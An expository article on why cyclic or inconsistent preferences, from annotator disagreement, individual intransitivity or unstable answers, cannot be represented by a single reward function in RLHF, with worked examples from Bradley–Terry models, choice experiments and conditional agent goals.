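# Cyclic and Inconsistent Preferences in Reward Specification for AI Systems

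## What is a cyclic preference, and why can no reward function express one?

A cyclic preference is a set of comparisons that runs in a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cycles matter in AI because developers train many systems on comparisons in which a person or another AI model picks the better of two outputs. The developer uses these comparisons to fit a reward function, which assigns each output a single number, and then trains the system to produce outputs with high rewards.

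Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue, and the chatbot drafts three answers. Answer A is two correct sentences, answer B is a full page of correct physics, and answer C is a friendly analogy with a small error. An annotator, who compares outputs for the developer, sees the answers two at a time. She picks A over B because B is far too long, B over C because of C's error, and C over A because A seems curt. Each choice makes sense on its own, but philosophers disagree about whether all three make sense together. Whichever answer gets the highest reward, the annotator prefers one of the other two.

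### Preferences, ties and gaps

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, treat a person's preferences as her answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, she says whether she prefers x, prefers y, or finds them equally desirable. In economists' standard notation, x ≽ y means that x is at least as desirable as y. Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. Indifference, x ∼ y, means that both hold.

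The relation ≽ is complete if, for every pair x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both). It is transitive if x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z. A preference cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. Osborne and Rubinstein use "preference relation" only for relations that are both complete and transitive, so by their definition a cyclic preference is not a preference relation, though the term is still in use.

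A cycle needs at least three options, and it can persist even if the annotator gives the same answer every time she compares the same two options. In a simple reversal, she answers one question in two ways, such as by picking A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists asymmetry (if A ≻ B, then not B ≻ A) as part of the usual meaning of strict preference, so a reversal suggests that she slipped or changed her mind.

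Indifference also differs from incompleteness, which is the lack of any answer. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses a survey that contains something like both. In it, 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities in pairs as places to spend a term abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Only 212 students answered for Paris and Milan, because 91 overlooked the question. Those 91 presumably had a view, and asking them would have filled the gap. Other gaps are harder to fill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. AI training data often don't distinguish indifference from incompleteness. The usual record, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, holds a prompt, a preferred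 response and a rejected one, with no place for a tie or for "I can't say".

### Why a circle has no numbers

A reward function r gives each answer a number. To express the annotator's strict preferences, it must give the better answer in each pair the higher number. Her three picks then require

r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A),

and so r(A) > r(A), which is false of every number.

More data or a larger neural network cannot help, because the argument applies to any r, however it was produced. More elaborate rewards do not help either. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) reviews several, including models for rankings of many responses and models that score several qualities separately. All of them base the final decision on a single score or a weighted sum, so they still assume transitivity.

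Conversely, if the number of options is finite, every complete and transitive preference relation can be represented by numbers. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by assigning 1 to the minimal options, meaning those that every option is at least as good as. They then assign 2 to the minimal options among the rest, and continue until every option has a number. If someone's preferences are a ≻ b ∼ c ≻ d, then d gets 1, b and c both get 2, and a gets 3. Only the order of the numbers matters, so replacing 1, 2 and 3 with −17, −1 and 5 would express the same preferences.

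The procedure works only if there is always a minimal option to remove, which completeness and transitivity guarantee. To find one, we can add the options one at a time and keep track of the worst so far, x. If a new option y is at least as good as x, then x is still the worst. If not, then x ≽ y by completeness. Every other option so far is at least as good as x, so by transitivity it is also at least as good as y, and y becomes the new worst. In the blue sky example, each answer beats one of the others, so there is no worst answer and the procedure cannot remove a first option.

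Finiteness is a mild condition here. A chatbot with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit can write only finitely many answers.

Incomplete preferences are a smaller obstacle than cyclic ones. If the annotator's strict preferences are transitive but leave some pairs unranked, a reward function can still match every preference she has, though it will also rank or tie those pairs.

Some failures of transitivity are milder than a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between neighbouring cups, yet she clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. Scores can represent these preferences if a strict preference requires the gap between two scores to exceed some threshold. According to the encyclopedia, when the set of options is finite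 and the threshold may vary from pair to pair, suitable scores exist if and only if there is no cycle of strict preferences.

Developers usually pool the choices of many annotators and work with the preference probability P(A≻B), the share of comparisons between A and B that A wins. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) extend the result to pooled preferences. They define a reward as capturing the majority's preferences if r(A) > r(B) whenever P(A≻B) > 1/2. Assuming no exact ties, they prove that such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, meaning a cycle in majority preferences. Such a cycle can occur even when every individual's ranking is transitive.

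They also prove that checking triples is enough to detect a cycle. Take a cycle of four, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A. If C ≻ A, then A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A is a cycle, and if A ≻ C, then A ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A is one. Any longer cycle can be reduced to three options in the same way.

### From comparisons to a trained system

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), like most other papers, represents the system as a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Training takes four steps.

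1. Sample outputs. The policy writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. Collect comparisons. An annotator, or a language model in the role of judge, picks the better of two answers. If annotators rank a longer list, developers often convert the ranking into pairs.
3. Fit a reward model. This is a learned function that gives each output a single number, and the developer adjusts it until the observed picks come out as likely as possible.
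4. Train the policy. The developer adjusts the policy to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

The last step maximises

average reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the new policy, π_ref is the starting policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The weight τ sets how much drift costs. In the ideal case the solution is simple: the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/τ). Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.5, and τ is 0.1. After training, the better-scoring answer is e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the other. Halpern and colleagues warn that optimisation can magnify small errors in the reward in just this way. Another method, direct preference optimization, uses the same solution to train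 the policy on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Step 3 needs a rule that connects rewards to picks. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A≻B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 1/2, and a much higher reward for A gives a probability close to 1. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

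The developer fits the rewards by minimising a loss. For one comparison with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)),

and the total loss is the sum over all comparisons. Suppose A currently has reward 2 and B has reward 1. The model then predicts that A wins with probability 0.73. If the annotator does pick A, the loss is 0.31. If she picks B, it is 1.31.

Now suppose ten annotators compare A and B, and seven pick A. With only this pair to fit, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the observed share of 0.7, which happens at a reward gap of log(7/3), or about 0.85. Training would therefore narrow the gap from 1 to 0.85. Rewards can fit this kind of disagreement because the three picks for B only make the gap smaller. A cycle needs three gaps that cannot exist together, so although training still returns a set of rewards, they cannot reproduce the cycle.

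Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change its output. Comparisons don't show how much a person likes the options overall. As Cattelan points out, two people can give identical answers to every comparison even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

### Transitive probabilities that fit no rewards

Transitivity has to change form once preferences are probabilities, and there are several versions of it. Cattelan gives the standard definitions. Suppose that P(A≻B) and P(B≻C) are both at least 1/2. Then:

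- weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A≻C) to be at least 1/2;
- moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(A≻C) to be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities;
- strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A≻C) to be at least the larger of them.

A Condorcet cycle of three options violates even the weak form of stochastic transitivity. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the strong form because, if A is preferred to B and B to C, the reward gap between A and C is the sum of two nonnegative gaps and so is at least as large as either. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) sets out the hierarchy, in which Bradley–Terry implies the strong form, the strong form implies the moderate, and the moderate implies the weak.

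But Bradley–Terry requires more than strong stochastic transitivity. Hamilton and colleagues trace the extra condition to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good. Write the odds of A over B as P(A≻B)/P(B≻A). In a Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply along a chain:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C).

If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 in each case. The odds of A beating C must then be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of about 69%.

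| P(A≻B) | P(B≻C) | P(A≻C) | Weak form | Strong form | Fits Bradley–Terry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | yes | no | no |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | no | no | no |

The bottom row is a cycle, since C beats A 60% of the time. The row with 0.60 throughout is transitive, and rewards of 3, 2 and 1 would put A, B and C in the right order, but no rewards can match its probabilities. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit has rewards of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. It predicts 0.57 for each neighbouring pair and 0.63 for A against C, instead of 0.60 for all three.

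Replacing the logistic function with another strictly increasing curve would not make the model fit, because if a score gap of g gives a probability of 0.6, a gap of 2g must give more than 0.6. The same problem affects every model in which the probability is an increasing function of a difference in scores, a property that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) calls linear stochastic transitivity.

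The Vienna survey contains a real case of this. Leaving out the students with no preference, St. Gallen beat Barcelona by 144 to 134 (52%), Barcelona beat Milan by 132 to 104 (56%), and St. Gallen beat Milan by 140 to 135 (51%). The majorities among all six universities are transitive, but 51% is lower than both of the other shares, so the observed figures violate the moderate and strong forms of transitivity. Cattelan fitted scores to these data with the Thurstone model, which is similar to Bradley–Terry but uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Barcelona scored 0.333 and St. Gallen 0.325, which reverses the direct vote between them even though the data contain no cycle. Margins this thin could easily be chance in a sample of 303.

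## How does human feedback become cyclic?

Cycles in human comparisons have three sources. Annotators with different rankings can produce a majority cycle even if each of them is perfectly consistent. A single annotator can have a cyclic preference, as in the blue sky example. And an annotator with no settled preference can give answers that form a cycle by chance. A dataset may look the same in all three cases, but a developer may want to preserve real disagreements and average out chance inconsistencies.

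### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose a large panel of annotators compares the three answers about the blue sky. A third of them want a quick, correct answer and rank A ≻ B ≻ C. Another third want an explanation, so they rank the page of physics first, the analogy second and the two bare sentences last (B ≻ C ≻ A). The remaining third are parents looking for something to read to a child. They like the analogy best and prefer the two bare sentences to a page of physics, so they rank C ≻ A ≻ B.

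| Group | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | A ≻ B ≻ C | A | B | A |
| Explanation | B ≻ C ≻ A | B | B | C |
| Parents | C ≻ A ≻ B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

Majorities of the panel prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is the standard example of a Condorcet cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet wrote about in 1785. Nobody on the panel made a mistake, and hiring more annotators from the same three groups would leave every majority at 2/3.

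When every annotator has transitive preferences, the strongest possible three-way cycle has 2/3 support at each step. Each annotator can agree with at most two of the three majority choices, because agreeing with all three would make her own preferences cyclic. Average support is therefore at most 2/3, so at least one choice has 2/3 support or less. If each step of a three-way cycle had 70% support, some annotators must have given cyclic answers.

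Whether majority preferences can form a cycle also depends on what annotators disagree about. Suppose they differ only in how long they like an answer to be, so that nobody ranks the medium-length answer last. The cycle short ≻ medium ≻ long ≻ short would require a majority to prefer short to medium. Since nobody ranks medium last, everyone in that majority must rank short ≻ medium ≻ long. A majority therefore prefers short to long, which contradicts the last step of the cycle. The same argument rules out the opposite cycle. Cycles become possible once annotators also disagree about something else, such as how much friendliness matters.

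### How likely is a majority cycle?

Real panels rarely split into equal thirds. Liu and colleagues simulated random splits of a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the splits produced a cycle.

They also proved that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that every annotator has a strict ranking of all the responses and that she draws it independently of the others. In the simplest version, which social choice theorists call impartial culture, all rankings are equally likely. With at least three annotators and n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is then at least

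1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

Three annotators can rank three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle appears only if they hold the three rankings in the table above, in any order, or the reverses of those three. These cases account for 12 of the 216 combinations, so the probability of a cycle is 1 in 18 if all combinations are equally likely. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate triples, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or about 44%. With 300 answers, it is above 99%.

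The more general version replaces impartial culture with the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator picks a response as her favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks her second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. If three responses have weights 3, 2 and 1, the one with weight 3 is her favourite half the time. A bound of the same form holds if all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, though its constants depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

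In the Luce model, an annotator ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards log λ, so majorities taken over the whole population would contain no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because the panel stays small while the number of responses grows. More and more responses then have almost equal weights, and a few annotators cannot reliably determine their order. For any fixed set of responses with unequal weights, a large enough panel would make these cycles disappear. It would not remove the cycle in the blue sky table, where the groups want different things.

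Real annotators are also likely to be less varied than the theorem assumes. If the weights have fixed bounds, even a page of gibberish has some minimum chance of beating an excellent answer, no matter how many responses there are. Annotators who share a language and a set of instructions would almost all reject the gibberish. Liu and colleagues call impartial culture a strong and potentially unrealistic assumption, and point out that annotators typically rank only a few responses. For three responses to one prompt, the 1-in-18 figure is a better guide than the limit, and it is probably too high. But a chatbot can write an enormous number of responses, so a cycle somewhere among them is still quite plausible.

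Some cycles matter little because another response beats every response in them. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses beat each other in a circle, with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, while a fourth, the Condorcet winner, beats all three. Under the same assumptions, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists also falls towards zero, but much more slowly. With three annotators and n responses, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses about halves it.

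### Tversky's gambles

It is harder to establish whether a single person can have cyclic preferences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a sensible-looking rule that would produce them. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, she takes the brighter one. Otherwise she takes the more experienced one. Suppose she has three applicants:

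| Applicant | IQ score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

Suppose an employer chooses the more intelligent of two candidates, but goes by experience when the difference in intelligence is small. She could pick X over Y and Y over Z on experience, but Z over X on intelligence. An annotator who ignored small differences in accuracy and went by style instead would be following the same kind of rule, so her preferences could also form a cycle.

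Tversky tested the idea with five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each one after that raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. The average winnings rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the chances only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance easy to ignore. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

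Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose answers showed this tendency. Over five weekly sessions, each compared every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five significantly by Tversky's test. One student took the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbours, yet chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time. Another described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards but, when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

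The spacing of the gambles greatly affected how many people gave cyclic answers. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 showed the cyclic pattern on the original gambles, compared with 6 when the gaps in chance were twice as wide and 8 when the gaps in prize were smaller. Tversky set out to show that reliable cycles are possible, and a study that selects its participants for cyclic answers cannot show how common cycles are.

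### One person with several rankings

A violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not by itself prove that a person has cyclic preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, explain why with a story about a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each in 20 out of 30 cases. The student starts to doubt her rationality, but she always picks whichever place is closer to the room where she has just taught, and her Monday, Wednesday and Friday classes are each in a different building.

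Her rankings on the three days are like those of the three groups in the blue sky table. Each day's ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when the student adds up the days. An annotator could produce the same pattern by caring most about detail in the morning and about brevity by the end of a long shift.

Regenwetter and colleagues turn this into a mixture model, in which a person has one transitive ranking at any moment but may have a different one later. The argument about majorities from earlier then applies to a single person, and it gives the triangle inequality:

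P(A≻B) + P(B≻C) + P(C≻A) ≤ 2.

The adviser's choices add up to exactly 2, so she passes. A second adviser in the story picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time, which means he picks C over A 30% of the time. He satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but his total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. No mixture of transitive rankings can produce that total.

With this test, Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant departure from the mixture model in only one of Tversky's eight participants. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis in which Iverson and Falmagne applied the correct test for weak stochastic transitivity and found only one significant violation in Tversky's data. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles and presenting each pair 20 times. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices,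 two departed significantly from the model, both from the same student. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three.

In another reanalysis of Tversky's data, however, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson (2005) used Bayesian methods to compare several models, and Tversky's conclusions did better than the alternatives. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the alternatives did not include a mixture of transitive rankings.

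### Choices built to cycle

Perhaps earlier researchers had simply used the wrong gambles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed theirs around a mathematical curiosity. In one of their sets, each gamble has three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10, 10 or 10.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

If the gambles are independent, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, and Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3. But Z pays more than X with probability 5/9, because Z always wins when it pays 27 and also wins when it pays 5 and X pays 3. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. This rule can be reasonable. In an example that Butler and Pogrebna take from earlier work by Butler and Blavatskyy, a fund manager rewards the broker who chooses the best-performing portfolio,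 regardless of the margin.

They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 such triples and asked about every pair twice. On the triple above, 59% of students gave cyclic answers the first time and 60% the second. On the other ten triples, the figure ranged from 4% to 35%. Butler and Pogrebna say random errors could produce a rate of at most 25%, and shifting transitive rankings a rate of at most 8/27, or about 30%.

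The ceiling on how often errors produce cycles is too low if some pairs are harder to compare than others. Suppose a student prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and never errs on those two pairs. If she tosses a coin between X and Z, she will give cyclic answers half the time. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, therefore estimated a separate error rate for each pair from repeated answers to the same question. If a person errs 10% of the time on a question and her real preference stays the same, her two answers will agree 82% of the time, because she is either right twice (81%) or wrong twice (1%). The model calculates the error rate from the rate of agreement, then estimates how many people really have each pattern of preferences.

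Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 triples, in an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of students. The cycles look real, but they ran opposite to the direction predicted by the rule behind the design, picking the likelier winner, so that rule cannot explain them. On the triple above, 26 students chose Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z both times, and no student gave the predicted cycle twice. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis generally supported the original evidence and that he and Pogrebna had been agnostic about the direction.

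A group study cannot show whether a few people cycle most of the time or many people cycle occasionally. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) therefore retested the four triples with the most cycles on 24 students, and dropped two who answered almost at random. Each student completed 30 short sessions within two hours and saw every pair twice per session, making each choice 60 times.

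Seven of the 22 students showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. One had a cyclic preference an estimated 95% of the time and another only 8%. For 20 of the 22, the most common pattern was transitive. Across all students and triples, cycles made up about 14% of the estimated preferences.

The older tests can miss a cycle. One student started with a mixture of patterns, then settled into a perfect cycle on all four triples for the last eight sessions. Over the whole experiment, however, the student's choice frequencies satisfied the triangle inequality on every triple and weak stochastic transitivity on three of the four. The older tests can also indicate a cycle where there is none. Birnbaum describes a person with a single transitive ranking who makes mistakes 10% of the time on two pairs and 30% of the time on the third. This person's total is 0.9 +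 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, the same as the second adviser's, so the second adviser might just be careless.

The main assumptions of Birnbaum's method are that preferences stay fixed within a session and that errors are independent. The model fitted poorly for three of the 22 students, including the one who settled into a cycle, though that student's last eight sessions are hard to explain without a cyclic preference. Some people probably do have cyclic preferences over some options. But Birnbaum chose these gambles because they had already produced cycles, and none of the experiments asked people to compare pieces of text. The rate of 7 in 22 is therefore weak evidence of how many annotators have cyclic preferences over chatbot answers.

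### Answers without a settled preference

In the cases so far, each person has real preferences, even if they shift or form a cycle. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that many annotations don't reflect a settled preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including a classic 1964 study in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Some respondents have no opinion and answer to be cooperative. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so their answer can change with the wording of the question or when it is asked.

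Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such instability in two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they score prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers used a language model to find similar items that the same person had scored and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs by the same person | 683 | 673 |
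| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Typical (median) annotator's own rate | 56% | 37% |

In PRISM, the typical annotator's rate is far above the overall rate, which is possible only if the less consistent annotators had relatively few similar pairs. The PluriHarms figure of 36% is probably too high as a measure of instability. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so different scores made sense. On the three pairs that differed only in wording, 29% of the scores were more than 15 points apart, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

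PRISM also contains 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to the same exchange. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as reflecting no real preference and 14 as reflecting preferences formed on the spot. They attributed four to problems such as careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled view. The classification depends partly on their own judgement of which exchanges give people something to have a preference about. Because the 44 cases include only inconsistent scores, these proportions don't describe annotations in general.

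Unstable answers can change what a developer learns. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency and doesn't average out. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetic, though, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to vary. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators this way improves the reward model.

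The study measured scores, not cycles, but the same instability would produce cycles in comparisons. If an annotator has no preference among three answers and picks at random from each pair, her three picks can come out in eight ways. Two of these are cycles, so she produces a cycle a quarter of the time. If she instead has a transitive ranking and errs independently on each pair with probability e, the chance of a cycle is e(1 − e), which is 9% when the error rate is 10% and 16% when it is 20%.

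If such errors are independent and less frequent than correct answers, asking again and taking the majority will eventually remove these cycles. Cycles are harder to remove when people form their preferences on the spot. Comparing A with B may draw the annotator's attention to length, B with C to accuracy, and C with A to tone. If her attention shifts the same way each time, she will repeat the same cycle, as in the original blue sky example. Whether she then has a cyclic preference or no settled preference is partly a matter of definition.

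### What data collection hides

Even if people's preferences contain many cycles, a developer may never see one. Many datasets have only two outputs per prompt, which is too few for a cycle. With three or more, a cycle appears only if annotators compare every pair that forms it. A cycle may also span several prompts. Annotators might prefer short answers to long ones on one prompt, long answers to friendly ones on another, and friendly answers to short ones on a third. A developer who checks each prompt separately would not find this cycle.

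Asking for a ranking also hides cycles. A ranking of K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, such as six pairs from four outputs, but these pairs can never form a cycle because the annotator had to put the outputs in order. In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, students ranked the three gambles in each triple between the two rounds of paired choices. Birnbaum points out that this step forces a transitive order. More than half of the students had just given cyclic answers about X, Y and Z, but their rankings could not show the cycle. Likewise, a person who scores each output once out of 100 cannot express a cycle, even if her paired choices would have formed one.

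Ranking might help an annotator work out what she really thinks, or it might just force her to drop one of her three judgements. The ranking alone doesn't show which happened. Ranking also removes only the cycles within one annotator's answers. Every person in the blue sky table gave a consistent ranking, and the majorities still formed a cycle. If only one person ranks the outputs for each prompt, the data can't show a majority cycle either.

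Other designs create cycles that nobody's preferences contain. If annotators must always pick a winner, someone who finds three outputs equally good and picks at random will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues make a similar criticism of the experiments on gambles and recommend letting people say they are indifferent. Splitting the pairs among different annotators can also create cycles. Suppose a developer draws three people at random from the population in the blue sky table and gives each person a different pair. Their answers will form the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%, and the reverse cycle about 4% of the time. The developer cannot tell from these three answers whether a cycle comes from disagreement between groups, a cyclic preference, or a mistake.

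Filtering the data can then hide these cycles. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, developers often drop or give less weight to comparisons on which annotators disagree. In a three-way cycle among transitive annotators, at least one majority is 2/3 or smaller, so a rule that keeps only comparisons with at least 75% agreement, for example, will break every such cycle. The remaining data will look transitive even if the population is split as in the table.

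To separate the three sources, a developer would need the same annotator to compare all three pairs at least twice in a short time, as in Birnbaum's sessions. Few datasets allow this. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

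## How do goals that mix self-interest with conditional concern for others produce cycles?

Cycles can also come from the goal itself, even if a single agent follows it without error. Suppose a developer builds an AI agent that negotiates for a user but should also be considerate of others. It seems natural to write this goal as a condition, so that the agent is generous when the user would lose little and otherwise puts the user first. A very small change in the wording of such a condition can determine whether it gives a consistent ranking of outcomes or a cycle.

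### A threshold rule that runs in a circle

In this hypothetical example, an agent chooses between outcomes that give something to itself (or its user) and something to another party.

| Outcome | Payoff to self | Payoff to other |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 10 |

The agent follows this rule: "If my payoffs differ by at most 1, choose what is better for the other. Otherwise choose what is better for me."

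- Between A and B, its own payoffs differ by 1, so it picks B, which gives the other party 5 instead of 0.
- Between B and C, its own payoffs again differ by 1, so it picks C.
- Between A and C, its own payoffs differ by 2, so it picks A.

The agent therefore has the cycle A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A. Moving from A to B is a small enough sacrifice, and so is moving from B to C, but moving from A to C is a larger sacrifice than the rule allows. Tversky's employer, who ignores small differences in IQ, has the same problem.

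The rule can produce cycles because of the words "at most 1". A rule that said "If my payoffs are equal, choose what is better for the other. Otherwise choose what is better for me" could never produce a cycle, because equality is transitive, meaning that if x equals y and y equals z, then x equals z. Being within 1 is not transitive, since 10 is within 1 of 9 and 9 is within 1 of 8, but 10 is not within 1 of 8.

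A developer could write the threshold rule into a training process without noticing. Guidelines for annotators might include the instruction, "If two answers are about equally useful to the user, pick the one that is fairer to other people. Otherwise pick the more useful one." An annotator who followed it perfectly could still give cyclic answers.

### A formula that cannot cycle

Economists usually describe concern for others with a formula. In a well-known one from 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt assume that people dislike inequality, whether they are behind or ahead. An outcome's score is

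own payoff − α × (amount by which I am behind) − β × (amount by which I am ahead),

where at most one of the two amounts is above zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the three outcomes get these scores:

- A: 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4
- B: 9 − 0.6 × 4 = 6.6
- C: 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 7

The result is the ranking C ≻ B ≻ A. Someone who minds being ahead much less, with β = 0.2, would score A, B and C at 8, 8.2 and 7, so her ranking would be B ≻ A ≻ C. No choice of weights can produce a cycle, because each outcome's score is the same whatever it is compared with.

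This formula is conditional too. An extra unit for the other party raises the score by β when the agent is ahead and lowers it by α when the agent is behind. This condition doesn't produce cycles because it depends only on the outcome being scored. The agent is ahead in A whether the alternative is B or C. The threshold rule's condition depends on which two outcomes are compared. The other party's payoff of 0 in A counts against A when the alternative is B, but not when it is C.

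If a condition depends only on the outcome being evaluated, the goal still ranks outcomes, however complicated the condition is and even if it has sudden jumps and exceptions. Cycles can arise when the condition depends on which two outcomes are being compared, but they do not always, as the version with equal payoffs shows.

The threshold rule is easy to repair in this example. The developer could tell the agent to keep at least 9 and, among the outcomes that allow this, to choose the best one for the other party. Outcomes below 9 come last, in order of the agent's own payoff, so the ranking is B ≻ A ≻ C. The agent will still give up 1 of the 10 it could have had, but it now judges the sacrifice against a fixed minimum. The developer has to choose that minimum in advance, which is harder if nobody knows what the best available deal will be.

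### Reciprocity and missing history

Another common form of conditional concern is reciprocity. Suppose an agent is generous to people who have helped it and selfish towards everyone else. It ranks the outcomes C ≻ B ≻ A after receiving help and A ≻ B ≻ C otherwise, and both rankings are transitive.

If the record of the agent's choices includes the payoffs but omits what the other party did, C beats A in some rows and A beats C in others. The record can also contain a cycle. If the agent happened to compare A with B and B with C after receiving help, but A with C after a refusal, the record would show B ≻ A, C ≻ B and A ≻ C. The threshold rule produces exactly the same choices, so a developer cannot tell from the record alone which kind of agent made them.

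Adding the history to the description of each outcome removes the cycle. "C after help" and "C without help" become different outcomes, and a reward function can score them differently. One such function is the agent's own payoff plus the other party's payoff multiplied by a weight *a*, where *a* = 1 after help and *a* = 0 otherwise.

| History | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
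| The other party helped | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| The other party did not help | 10 | 9 | 8 |

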